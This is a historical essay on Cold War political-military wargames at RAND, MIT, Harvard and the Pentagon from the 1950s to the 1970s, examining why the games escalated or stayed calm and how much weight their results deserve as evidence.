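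Emery answers that self-interest should have produced restraint in both games. Since only one stayed free of nuclear war, he concludes that something else must have restrained its players. This conclusion doesn't follow, because nuclear war was not equally damaging in the two games. Under the mathematicians' table, a country could start a nuclear war and keep most of its people, capital and forces. The social scientists did not specify the losses, and their players had to imagine a real war. An entirely selfish player could reasonably use hydrogen bombs in the mathematicians' game and avoid them in the social scientists' game.

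The players in the social scientists' game may also have had little reason to use nuclear weapons. They started from the world as it was, or as it might soon be, rather than from a war. In the fourth round, the Soviet team made no aggressive move that might have called for a nuclear response. Restraint is much stronger evidence when a team is losing a battle and has nuclear weapons available, as in some of the later MIT games.

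The procedure encouraged caution. The referees could reject a move that did not fit a country's past behaviour. Bessner writes that players had to justify every move in writing from their expert knowledge, and that this prevented outrageous decisions, though the written rules allowed the referees to demand reasons without always requiring them. A player who wanted to launch a nuclear attack still had to be ready to defend it to colleagues and diplomats, which might discourage even people who felt little sympathy for the imaginary victims.

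The two groups also wanted different things from their games. Speier and Goldhamer hoped to teach analysts how hard political decisions were, so that the analysts could advise the government on how to achieve its aims without a nuclear war. Bessner traces this approach to Karl Mannheim, Speier's teacher in Germany, who wanted students to learn politics by working out how politicians could respond to current events. Some of the game's designers also played in it. Two of them, Goldsen and Victor Hunt, made up most of the American team in the fourth round and had good reason to play responsibly.

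The mathematicians were testing whether their new rules worked, and opening with hydrogen bombs is a natural thing to try in an early test. Emery says it is not certain why their players used nuclear weapons, and he acknowledges that they may have been pushing the game's limits on purpose or may not have taken it seriously.

RAND recorded the whole of the mathematicians' two-week game in 1954, but Emery found that RAND no longer had a machine that could play the recordings. The recordings might show whether the players hesitated before the final war or treated it as a joke. They would not isolate the effect of realism, because the two games had different players, rules, aims and starting situations, and each group played only a few times. To isolate it, the designers would have needed similar players to face the same crisis in both forms of the game.

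Davison's account is good evidence that the social scientists' game involved its players emotionally, but the evidence that emotion prevented nuclear war is much weaker. For a modeller, it is more useful to compare how heavily the two games penalised disaster. If players use nuclear weapons readily in a rule-bound game, the first thing to check is the penalty its rules set for nuclear war.

### What became of the two methods

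The mathematicians and the social scientists did not persuade each other. Helmer said the first game had raised his hopes that a game with many players could become the basis for a model of international politics. Mood expected fast computers to let a game include many more factors without becoming harder to play. The mathematicians' work led RAND towards games that people played with computers, and quantitative methods remained dominant there. The social scientists remained marginal at RAND throughout the 1950s. Bessner notes that RAND's analysts eventually decided the political game took too much time from their other work.

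Some of RAND's quantitative researchers also doubted that games could predict anything. Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, had warned that realistic games soon become too complicated to repeat, and that making them easy to repeat means leaving too much out. Real Life's *command and control* quotes a 1957 memo in which he wrote that a game's value lay in teaching players "to consider carefully all their resources", not in predicting the future or testing a war plan. Speier saw the value of games in much the same way.

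The disagreement over whether games should be free-form or rigid lasted much longer. In the RAND paper *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) summarised the complaint that free-form games were unscientific because nobody could replicate them and they produced no tangible research results. But in rigid games, players usually could not explore interesting alternatives that the designers had left out. Shubik and Brewer's compromise was a one-person computer game with partly fixed rules.

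The free-form game did better outside RAND. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) recommended it for education, for finding new research problems, and for testing a strategy before it was tried in practice. The State Department had asked to join during the first round, and by 1958 it was considering the game for training diplomats. RAND's social scientists gave talks on it at universities and military colleges, and West Point and Columbia University started games of their own. Davison and his colleague Paul Kecskemeti helped bring the method to MIT, where Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it for students and officials. The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency then adopted it too, on the advice of a former RAND researcher.

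## Crisis games at MIT, Harvard and the Pentagon, 1958–1972

The players in RAND's free-form games had little reason to use nuclear weapons. When the method spread to MIT and the Pentagon, organisers often began with a military emergency and put serving officials on the teams. This brought the games closer to the situations that strategists had modelled. Thomas Schelling, who designed several of these games, expected them to turn nuclear quickly, but he had great difficulty getting the players to escalate at all.

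### Who ran the games

In the autumn of 1958, Lincoln Bloomfield, who directed the games at MIT, invited senior scholars and officials to Endicott House, an MIT conference centre, to spend three days playing out a coup against Poland's Communist government. The game had ten teams, some of which represented groups of countries in Africa, Asia or Latin America, because the organisers expected the crisis to reach the United Nations. Bloomfield called Poland a "bomb-line" problem, like Berlin or Formosa (now Taiwan). Such a game could be over in five minutes if one side had no real choice but to use its strategic forces. He concluded from the Polish game that such a crisis need not lead to fighting if the teams faithfully imitated the governments they represented.

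Schelling, who was at Harvard, wanted a game with more military moves. RAND's limited-war games fixed the limits in advance, including which weapons players could use. He thought the two sides in the Korean War had discovered the limits as they fought, and he wanted to see whether players would do the same. He worked out a format with Bloomfield and their colleague Max Millikan, and they tried it in 1960 on an imaginary crisis in Iran. Schelling recalled this when scholars at Harvard interviewed him in 1988, and the transcript is in Gould (2003), *Living in the Question?*, an oral history of the Berlin crisis.

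The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran a separate series. By 1965 it held games for senior or cabinet-level officials three or four times a year, according to the *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965), a record in the Hoover Institution's wargaming archive. It also ran games for mid-ranking officers and their civilian counterparts.

### The Berlin game of September 1961

In August 1961, East Germany closed the border in Berlin and began to build the wall. Nine days later, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, sent officials a plan for a game about what might happen next. He asked RAND to prepare it and, because he thought a leak would be very damaging, gave it the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" (Nitze, 1961, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*).

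The plan called for Blue and Red teams of four people each, drawn from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department. In each of the first four sessions, each team would write a strategy that included its immediate moves, the enemy moves it expected and its response to each, so that Control could carry events forward to the next decision. In the fifth session, the teams would read each other's papers and estimate how the crisis would end, and in the sixth everyone would discuss the game.

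Nitze wanted the teams to find the best strategies consistent with each side's objectives rather than imitate the real governments, so the game would explore "what each side could do, not what they would do". He wanted officials to practise conveying their intentions through military moves and judging the enemy's intentions from its behaviour. He did not expect the game to predict outcomes or test policies, because it had too many arbitrary elements and a single game could not prove much.

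The Hoover Institution's archive entry, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), dates the game to 8–11 September and lists four moves and about four players on each team. It also mentions a Berlin game at Camp David, the president's country retreat, from 29 September to 1 October. Schelling remembered that the first game was at Camp David too. Most players were at about the level of deputy assistant secretary. Schelling named Carl Kaysen of the White House as a player, and the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the archive, names Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. Nitze's list also has more famous names, such as the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, but it shows only whom he hoped to invite.

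In a video for the Hoover Institution, Schneider says the crisis began as a domestic episode and quickly became a confrontation between the superpowers. Schelling described the Berlin games similarly. They usually opened with an uprising in East Germany, and Soviet troops then moved in and took over Berlin. About 7,000 American and 5,000 or 6,000 British and French soldiers might then need rescue or reinforcement. Blue might send a column down the motorway to Berlin with orders to keep moving, clear any obstacles and shoot if the other side shot first. Schelling called these games of chicken, in which each team tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other.

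The September game ended with little changed and both teams believing they had won. Schneider says there was some conventional violence but no nuclear war. Ferguson remembered even less fighting in the Berlin play and said its most striking result was "our inability to get a fight started". He was speaking 27 years later and may have been thinking of both games, or may not have counted a minor clash as a fight.

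### Why the crises died down

Schelling and Ferguson originally intended the first Berlin game to study how the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, would behave in a crisis. They had visited its headquarters in Omaha and asked officers whether they would ever launch the bombers on warning of an attack. Schelling expected war in Europe to turn nuclear so fast that the important decisions would come from Omaha. But he told the broadcaster WGBH (now GBH) in 1986 that nothing much ever happened at the headquarters, even after many games. Few of the simulated wars came close to any use of nuclear weapons.

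At Harvard, Schelling said the crises tended to "damp down". Control had to invent accidents and misunderstandings to keep them going, and without these the games could have ended by noon on Saturday. Even then, false information rarely provoked an aggressive move.

Schelling thought the main reason was that senior American officials were cautious and would not do in a game what they considered reckless in real life. They expected the same caution from Soviet leaders. They also believed that war would begin as soon as American and Soviet troops fired on each other, so Red preferred to confront the Americans with East German soldiers. The players cared how they did because they took pride in their judgement and sometimes felt that their reputations in Washington depended on their performance. Schelling had never seen people so involved in an imaginary situation.

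Powell's version of the formal theory of brinkmanship predicts cautious play, so the calm in these games does not refute the theory. But the games are evidence against what Schelling himself expected, and against any doctrine that assumed a clash in Berlin would lead almost automatically to nuclear war.

The games are weaker evidence about whether a crisis can get out of control. Schelling's theory relies on accidents and on subordinates whom leaders cannot fully direct, but the games had no pilots or border guards, and only Control could introduce an accident. The games tested whether officials would escalate on purpose, and most of them wouldn't. Ash Carter, a Harvard specialist in nuclear command who later became secretary of defense, suggested adding the people who operated the forces. Schelling replied that others had tried games with two levels of players, but the senior players had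 not taken them seriously.

Carter also offered a less reassuring explanation for the calm. Each team made some tough moves and some mild ones, and the mild ones took effect sooner. A team might order a mobilisation that needed a week and send a conciliatory message that arrived within the hour. The team felt it was being tough, but its opponent saw mostly conciliation. If Carter was right, part of the restraint came from stopping the game after a few simulated days, before the tougher moves had taken effect.

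Americans also played both sides. David Welch, another of the Harvard scholars, pointed out that Soviet officials he had spoken to had considered Berlin much less dangerous than the Americans had. Schelling admitted that nobody could know whether Soviet players would have acted differently, but he thought the Red teams revealed something about Washington. When men such as Nitze played Red, they chose what they thought a wise Soviet leader would do, which was far less bold than the Soviet Union they described in speeches. Schelling would have liked a Red team determined to get the Americans out of Berlin whatever the consequences, but he doubted that sensible players would accept that aim if pursuing it might destroy the Soviet Union.

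Ferguson concluded that deterrence had worked. Schelling guessed that without nuclear weapons, the games would probably have produced some kind of conflagration, perhaps even a conventional war. Later in the same discussion, however, he said the players feared around a million casualties, and that it made no difference whether they also feared twenty or thirty million. The designers would have needed to run the same crisis without nuclear weapons to separate the weapons' effect from a general fear of war.

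### Signals, speed and agreed stages

Although the crises stayed calm, the players often misunderstood each other. After each game, both teams read the other's papers and could compare what a move was meant to convey with how the other side had understood it. Schelling said the most dramatic lesson was that each team had been too confident the other would understand its implicit messages. A team would plan the exact details of a move for their effect on the enemy, who would miss many of them completely.

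This is good evidence against the assumption that signals are legible, and it is stronger because the players on both sides were American. Blue and Red came from the same government and shared a language, and many of the players probably knew each other. If they could not read each other's moves, officials in Moscow and Washington would probably have done worse. The models leave out how the opponent interprets a move. Misreading usually did not lead to war in these games, so they do not show that it does.

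Schelling told GBH about two more findings. One was that acting promptly often mattered more than acting on a large scale. A platoon could be enough to confront the Soviet forces if it was available within 24 hours. After that, the job needed a company, and if no company was ready within 72 hours, something larger still. In the games, the small step stopped being useful while the team deliberated. Kahn's ladder ranks moves mainly by how violent or extensive they are, and a government that thinks this way may believe it can wait and choose its rung later. But leaders can choose only among the steps that would still work, which counts against the assumption of controllable steps. The exact hours are less reliable, because they depended on how Control judged each deployment.

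The other finding came from a game with American, British, French and German players. Their governments had agreed to treat a crisis as having three stages and to make decisions in advance for each, and the game was meant to test how much this helped. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the plan's main effect was to shift the argument from what to do next to which stage they had reached. A player who opposed an action could argue that the conditions for it did not yet exist.

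Strategists often recommended committing in advance to make a threat believable, but an agreement to act when a certain condition arises binds allies only if they agree that it has arisen. The stages therefore failed to turn four governments into the single decision-maker that the models assume. Like an escalation ladder, they also depended on everyone being able to tell how far a conflict had escalated. Schelling described only one such game, and from memory, but the mechanism is easy to understand and doesn't depend on anything specific to Berlin.

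### Did a game produce the hotline?

RAND Europe's 2020 brochure *A focus on gaming for research* credits a 1961 RAND game, presumably the Berlin game, with the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. It gives no evidence, and the dates count against the claim.

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that a hotline was suggested, without success, as early as 1958. Schelling seems to have been among those who suggested it that year, so he may have brought the idea to the games rather than taken it from them. In 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, published an open letter urging the American and Soviet leaders to set up a direct telephone line with interpreters on call day and night. In the letter, quoted in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, he wrote that the line's purpose would be to prevent an accidental war.

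The two governments set up a direct link only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Miller writes that the United States proposed the link on 12 December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two countries signed an agreement on 20 June. The link, a teletype rather than the brochure's "red telephone", opened on 30 August.

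The Berlin games may have made some officials more willing to support a hotline, since they showed how badly two sides could communicate through military moves. But when the scholars at Harvard asked Schelling and Ferguson in 1988 what the games had taught, neither mentioned the hotline.

There is better evidence that the games affected how officials experienced the Cuban crisis. During the crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in Schelling's games, remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". This is one player's impression of what the decisions felt like, and it does not show that the games predicted the crisis or changed its outcome.

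### Pauly's study of twenty-six games

Schelling was describing his own games from memory. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, instead used written records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. The opponents included both nuclear and non-nuclear countries. The records often include long discussions after the games, in which players explained their decisions.

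Pauly wanted to know why American officials were so reluctant to use nuclear weapons. He took five explanations from earlier research and looked for each one in what the players had said. A game could count towards several explanations. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives the totals:

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | What players worried about | Games in which it appears |
|---|---|---|
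| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | The weapons would not help, or conventional ones would do better | 9 |
| Reputation | The user would lose standing | 8 |
| Ethics | Using the weapons would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | Using them would set an example | 1 |

The deterrence result fits the strategists' models well, but the results for practicality and reputation fit less easily. An exchange model starts from the damage a weapon can do, and these players often could not see how that damage would get them what they wanted. In models of brinkmanship, concern for reputation is usually a reason to stand firm, whereas in these games it was a reason to hold back. Neither result contradicts the mathematics, but a modeller would need to change the payoffs so that using a nuclear weapon harms the user politically even when the enemy cannot retaliate.

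Ludvik's review praises the study's use of new evidence but doubts how much it proves. He objects that the totals cannot show whether any one reason would have been enough by itself. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only reason in one, SIGMA I-64. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared with another reason, so they may have mattered only in combination.

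Ludvik also disputes about a quarter of Pauly's coding. In a 1972 game, EPSILON 72, players said they had seen no real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited action, and that nobody could assure them the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence, although the first part sounds like practicality. The organisers of another game, DETEX, had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly coded this as ambiguous, while Ludvik would accept practicality. However it is coded, DETEX is unusually good evidence of restraint because the game was designed to encourage nuclear use.

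That matters because Ludvik's most serious objection is that the study says too little about the scenarios. If a crisis gave nobody a reason to use nuclear weapons, the fact that nobody used them needs no explanation. His example is POLEX I, which the study's appendix describes only as a "Poland crisis". He asks whether it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene. POLEX I was almost certainly Bloomfield's game at Endicott House. Bloomfield thought a nuclear war over Poland was possible, which partly answers Ludvik, but the game's ten teams and the expected debate at the United Nations suggest that much of it was diplomacy.

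Ludvik accepts that the records give little support to the idea of a nuclear taboo, a shared moral rule against using the weapons. He argues that officials who believed in one would have mentioned it more often. Their relative silence is weak evidence against a taboo, because moral reluctance could have kept the subject from coming up, leaving nothing in the records to code as ethics. Ferguson could not recall any discussion of using nuclear weapons in the Berlin games, but he remembered "a real sense of human responsibility" among players who had no wish to kill tens of millions of Russians.

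Pauly also found that officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Ludvik takes this as a warning to researchers who use surveys of the public to explain what leaders do. Officials may have been more cautious because they knew more about the weapons or because they had more to lose by looking reckless in front of colleagues, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

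The officials who played were standing in for the president, the only person who could order a nuclear attack. Schelling did not want a president to play. He thought a president would be the only player wondering how he looked to the others, and that nobody should watch him rehearse what he would do in a crisis. The records therefore show how advisers reasoned, and a president hearing their advice might have decided differently.

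### The SIGMA games and graduated pressure

In the early 1960s, American officials considered bombing North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Under the strategy of graduated pressure, the United States would begin with limited attacks and increase them step by step until North Vietnam's leaders decided that the war was not worth the damage. The strategy applied the logic of the escalation ladder to a conventional war. It assumed that North Vietnam had a breaking point, that the United States could reach it without unacceptable losses, and that American leaders could control how far the war escalated.

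The Joint War Games Agency tested these ideas in a series called SIGMA. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) dates the series from 1962 to 1967. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Each game took nearly a thousand hours of work to design and run.

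After the first game, in 1962, the Red team said it had meant to win even if this took years, while Blue had seemed to want only to avoid losing. The lesson drawn at the time was that any American troops sent into such a war "will be there for some time".

SIGMA I-64 took place on 6–9 April 1964, according to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). It used three teams of about fifteen players each to test America's proposed strategies in an escalating conflict in Vietnam. The report concluded that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public. It also warned that an undeclared war would raise moral and legal questions, and that it would be difficult to establish how far Communist governments were involved.

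In 1964 the director of the game wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam was then able to deliver by air and commando raids, and still keep up its pressure on the South. This claim is narrower than later summaries suggest, because he was not describing the far larger campaign that the United States began in 1965. But George Ball, the under secretary of state, drew the wider conclusion that same year, when he asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why they were contemplating an air attack on the North even though a recent game had shown that it would not work. John McCone, the director of the CIA, also recorded that the games had reduced his confidence in bombing.

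LeMay complained that the games did not give enough weight to air power. He had an interest in the answer but had identified a real weakness. In a free-form game, Control decides what bombing achieves, and Red decides whether to give in. North Vietnam therefore held out because the umpires and the Red players, most of them American officials, judged that it would. Several games reached the same result with different players and rules, but one agency ran them all, so they were not fully independent.

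The Blue teams' conduct depended less on Control. In game after game, they tried to bomb North Vietnam into submission and failed. In September 1966, with the real war well under way, Blue and Control were still arguing about when and how bombing might bring North Vietnam to negotiate. Control also thought American public opinion might matter more than the Blue team had assumed.

These results count mainly against the assumption of known payoffs. Powell's theory treats a crisis as a contest won by the side willing to hold out longer, and the Red team of 1962 described its strategy in much the same way. The theory could be right and American officials wrong about which side would hold out longer. The games also included Congress and the public, which a model of two governments leaves out.

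Evidence from outside the games supported Red's view. RAND interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and some defectors and found them highly motivated because they believed they were fighting a new colonial power. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work on the war, told a panel at the Hoover Institution (2024) that RAND presented these findings to McNaughton in 1964. He replied that if they were true, the United States was fighting on the wrong side.

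### Foresight, hindsight and policy

The Hoover Institution's account of the panel makes stronger claims for the games. It says they predicted the dates on which the United States began its bombing campaign and landed marines at Da Nang, the need for as many as 500,000 troops, and the protests at home. But Control wrote the scenarios and set the calendar, and its staff worked in the Pentagon, where officers were already planning for war. If the dates came from Control, they may show only that the staff knew what their colleagues were planning. Schneider warned the audience against judging a game by whether it had predicted the future.

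The warnings about public support, a long war and the limits of bombing are more impressive because they appear in the reports with reasons. But people remember them because the war went badly. To judge how much weight to give such warnings, a historian would also need to count the Pentagon games whose warnings did not come true.

American policy did not follow the games, partly because senior officials disagreed about their value. Schneider and Ganz found that Bundy, LeMay and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, all attacked the games as useless or biased. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. That was the point in dispute, since graduated pressure worked only if North Vietnam's leaders calculated as he expected. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Lyndon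 Johnson.

Johnson might have made the same decision even if he had read the SIGMA reports. The historian Mark Moyar told the panel that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought defeat would be far worse, because other countries in Asia would then fall to Communism. The SIGMA games examined what would happen if the United States fought, but gave no comparable account of what would happen if it stayed out.

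## RAND's European crisis games of 1964 and the dispute over evidence

The crises in Schelling's Berlin games usually died down, but three crisis games at RAND escalated sharply. Averch and Lavin (1964) describe them in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, a memorandum for the US Air Force. The American team tried to raise the pressure in small steps, as the escalation ladder suggests, then switched to large jumps. Averch and Lavin thought RAND's setup of the games was partly responsible. In the same year, three men who knew RAND's games well argued over whether results like these were evidence of anything.

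### Three games and their changing rules

William Jones designed the procedures for all three games. Each was set during an intense European crisis in the late 1960s, and the players could escalate to conventional war, battlefield nuclear weapons or general war. Both sides had enough nuclear forces to survive a first strike and do unacceptable damage in return. The United States was weaker in the area of the crisis but had publicly promised to defend it.

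| Game | Playing time | How the teams worked |
|---|---|---|
| North Flank | Two afternoons in a row | Five players on each side, with Blue playing the United States and Norway; both teams explained their plans in a joint seminar |
| Central Front | Five mornings in a row | The teams met separately, and each captain had to produce a single decision, usually by a vote |
| South Flank | Two weeks, with the teams meeting on alternate mornings | Blue had a president and secretary of state in one section and a secretary of defense and chief of staff in another; Red had no assigned roles |

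In North Flank, each team had about an hour to agree on plans for the next stage of the crisis. This was too short to reconcile five people's opinions, and the team leaders were reluctant to impose their own. Each team then presented its plans with the other team in the room, and Control ruled on what would have happened. The teams therefore heard the enemy's last secret plan before making their next one, which no real government could do. Averch and Lavin's most serious complaint was that the game mostly assessed how military forces would perform and showed little about how leaders would decide to use them.

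For Central Front, the designers separated the teams and put a member of Control in each room to record the arguments, including those that lost the vote, and to speak for the team's allies. Control chose a period, each team wrote plans for it, and Control then worked out how the two sets of plans interacted. This created a new difficulty, as players objected that in a real crisis they would have kept changing their plans as news came in.

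In South Flank, the teams took turns, so each could respond to the other's latest move and had time for research. The two sections of Blue could communicate only in writing or in formal meetings, and Control screened the papers and attended the meetings, so the military section got a filtered view of Red and the political section could not get military facts quickly. Averch and Lavin still preferred this version.

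### How small steps led to large jumps

In the first two games, Red seized territory or tried to change the legal status of Berlin. In the third, it exploited a quarrel between two smaller countries. Blue cared less about the places than about how a defeat would affect the balance of power in Europe. It insisted that Red restore the previous situation before any talks began, because a ceasefire would give Red time to consolidate its gains. Red used the crises to try to break up NATO, and warned Blue's allies of the danger they were in.

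Escalation divided the Blue teams more than any other subject. Some players wanted small steps, each adding as little as possible to what Blue was already doing. They argued that a small step would signal Blue's intentions and test Red's without much violence, and that if it failed, Blue could take the next smallest one. They also argued that Red would have less reason to change its aims and more opportunities to back down. Other players replied that Red could predict small steps and, with its local military advantage, match them. They preferred large jumps, which would leave Red unable to calculate the risk of going on. Averch and Lavin called the two approaches "continuous" and "quantum" escalation.

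The teams settled on a compromise, which was to start with small steps and switch to large jumps if the small ones failed.

Red had few such debates. It answered tit for tat, matching what Blue did or doing slightly less. This was enough to frustrate Blue, because Blue was trying to reverse something that had already happened. Red could also present Blue as the aggressor, and it didn't need to predict Blue's next move.

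After several small steps, the Blue players in all three games decided that Red would match whatever they did, so more pressure at that level would be useless. They then moved to much greater violence without testing Red's intentions further. Averch and Lavin concluded that Blue had often applied too little pressure at first and too much later.

Red had not wanted this either. It would have settled for small political gains and seemed willing to withdraw once it saw that Blue would accept very heavy losses, but Blue had difficulty convincing it. The Red players saw matching Blue's moves as the minimum needed to protect their position. But Blue would rather escalate than accept a defeat in Europe, so matching had much the same effect as choosing rapid escalation.

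The large jumps created another problem. Each side could still devastate the other after a first strike, so Red had good reason to doubt that Blue would go much further over a limited stake. Blue had to convince Red that it might act irrationally, but Red dismissed its attempts as bluff. Averch and Lavin cite a 1959 lecture by Daniel Ellsberg on the political uses of madness and list him among the participants in the games, so the players may not have invented the tactic under pressure. Its failure is more informative because it contradicted a theory that people at RAND already knew.

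These results count against the belief that a government can climb the escalation ladder one rung at a time and stop where it likes. The teams chose every step deliberately, and no pilot or border guard disobeyed them, but each side misread the other's moves, as the teams in Schelling's games had. The results weaken Brodie's hope that a limited use of force could check a war more than they weaken Kahn's list of options.

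Averch and Lavin left the detailed results for later reports and did not state in their memorandum which weapons the teams used. The games therefore provide little evidence about whether escalation would have stopped at the nuclear threshold.

### Vague threats and missing exits

Both teams usually warned that the crisis might lead to general war, but seldom named an action they would take if the other side missed a deadline. The players thought a specific threat would commit their own prestige to carrying it out and the enemy's to defying it, invite an equally specific threat in reply, and remove uncertainty that might be holding the enemy back. These general warnings fit Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance better than the older advice to make threats believable by binding oneself to act.

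Neither team gave the other an easy way to retreat. Blue feared that a public concession would look weak and leave Red with what it had taken. Red did not recognise that Blue would accept only a return to the previous situation. Early in South Flank, Blue offered to use its influence with one of the smaller countries to get Red something it wanted if Red restrained the countries it was helping. The crisis escalated anyway, and Blue's political section decided that any face-saving gesture might make matters worse.

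Averch and Lavin thought such gestures were also rare in real crises. Their main example was the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States did not appear to have offered one. The public did not yet know that President Kennedy had promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. His brother Robert delivered the promise to the Soviet ambassador in a private meeting, a kind of contact the games did not allow.

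### How much the rules contributed

Averch and Lavin warned that the structure of the games had encouraged escalation. Every message between Blue and Red passed through Control, which could refuse to deliver it. Ambassadors could not talk in private, and neither side could send an unofficial messenger whom it could later disown. With so little other information, the teams tended to treat a diplomatic note as a sign of weakness unless a military move came with it. Waiting also looked weak, and a team that waited often lost options it wanted to keep.

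Control, which knew both sides' plans, made the allies' decisions, and found that it could reasonably play an important smaller country only by keeping it silent or having it waver. In South Flank, Blue learned that one such country had not answered a diplomatic note, and acted on its interpretation of the silence. Red heard that the same country's loyalty was wavering, and told Control of its own willingness to yield to Blue's terms. Control then changed the country's behaviour so that the game could continue.

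One of the three crises might therefore have ended in a settlement if Control had not intervened. Averch and Lavin do not say how much of the escalation came after the intervention. Control needed a crisis that lasted long enough to study, but events after it intervened are poor evidence that the crisis would have grown by itself.

The speed of escalation in the games is also doubtful. Averch and Lavin thought a real crisis might escalate much more slowly, because governments would have more diplomatic options at each level of violence. They left open whether it would escalate as far.

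Red's behaviour had little historical precedent. The Soviet Union could have answered the American blockade of Cuba by putting pressure on Berlin, but did not. Averch and Lavin knew of no crisis in which the Soviets had persisted as Red did. Red's persistence also conflicts with the Soviet caution that Brodie emphasised. Averch and Lavin admitted that their Red teams had not adequately simulated Soviet decision-making. They suggested using specialists on the Soviet Union or giving Red a bureaucracy of its own.

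But poor communication probably does not explain everything. In North Flank, the teams heard each other's plans in the seminar, and Blue still came to see Red as an opponent that would match its every move. The pattern appeared whether the teams had two afternoons or two weeks, which is some evidence that it did not depend on the timetable. The three games were not independent, though, because they shared a designer and some players, and in all of them Blue was locally weaker and could not negotiate properly.

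The most durable part of the finding is a problem with using small steps as a test. A test is useful only if different opponents respond to it differently. A Red team that would fight to keep its gains might match a small step, but so might one that would soon give them up. To use invented numbers, suppose Blue thinks these two kinds of opponent are equally likely. The determined one always matches a small step, and the less determined one matches it nine times in ten. After three matched steps, the probability that Red is determined is

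0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.58.

Blue has learned very little from Red matching three steps in a row, although it may feel like proof of Red's determination. If a less determined opponent matched each step only half the time, the same three responses would raise the probability of a determined Red to 0.89. Blue therefore learns more from a small step when a less determined opponent would find it hard to match. Red could easily match Blue's steps because it was stronger in the area. This reasoning holds whether or not Control distorted the games.

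### Levine's objections

In 1964 Schelling, Jones and the RAND analyst Robert Levine circulated a series of drafts about crisis games through RAND's internal mail. Levine had taken part in the work that Averch and Lavin described. He republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he felt the issues were still relevant, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007).

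Levine called the scenarios "ersatz history" because they could depart far from present events, and the players "ersatz people" because they lacked the characteristics of the leaders they represented. A Horse of Peas reports that he thought these two biases together made games a poor source even of hypotheses.

Averch and Lavin's games show why he was worried. The scenarios gave Red a local advantage and left Blue having to undo a change, and much of what Blue did followed from that. Their doubts about Red support his complaint about the players. But researchers can still get a true idea from an unrealistic game and check it another way. The bias does more harm by limiting which ideas come up. For example, three games about Soviet pressure on Europe were unlikely to show how a crisis might grow out of an American mistake.

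Levine also feared that people who had played out one plausible course of events would come to think it probable, because it would seem more real to them than the courses they had not played. Supporters of games cannot easily answer this objection, because the involvement they valued in players is also likely to make the outcome more memorable. A designer can reduce the danger by playing the crisis several times or by recording the choices that players rejected, as Control did in Central Front, but neither method shows how likely any outcome is.

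His last objection was that people would use game results as evidence when the results had no such value. He thought there was a good chance that readers would take a result as a "confirmed policy conclusion" if its wording allowed them to. Averch and Lavin's memorandum illustrates the risk. Early on, they call crisis games doubtful sources of conclusions about crises, but at the end they report that the games "consistently suggested" that being able to expand local forces quickly was extremely important. Their sponsor was the Air Force, which had an obvious interest in moving troops and supplies. But the scenarios had placed the United States at a military disadvantage in every crisis, so the players were almost bound to want reinforcements.

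### Schelling's and Jones's replies

Schelling replied that a game must have at least two "separate decision centers", neither of which has full access to the other's plans, arguments or information. Such a game can produce misunderstandings, bargaining, dares and intimidation, which he thought a single person or a team working together could not. He compared the problem to that of an artist who hides a face in a picture. The artist cannot judge how hard the face is to find because he cannot stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to someone else.

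Schelling returned to the idea in a 1987 essay, writing that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling*, 2020).

This is a convincing defence of games as a way to discover things. The Red players thought they were doing the minimum, while the Blue players saw an opponent who would match anything. An analyst who wrote both parts would have known what Red meant, and would have had to choose to make Blue misunderstand it. Averch and Lavin made a similar case when they observed that a scenario writer cannot be surprised.

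Schelling's argument does not resolve the problem of "ersatz people", however. A Soviet general might easily see something that a RAND analyst would miss. Separate teams can also misunderstand each other for reasons that would not arise between governments. Averch and Lavin thought some of the misperceptions in Central Front were artificial because Control had blocked information that real leaders would have had. A researcher can draw a lesson from a misunderstanding only after establishing that it came from the teams' different points of view and not from the way Control handled their messages.

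Jones answered the complaint about invented history by arguing that a designer could get a plausible scenario for three or four years ahead by taking today's newspapers and adding only tomorrow's equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict to last until 1970, and Greece and Turkey to keep quarrelling over Cyprus. He was right about both. Israel fought its neighbours in 1967 and 1973, and Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974.

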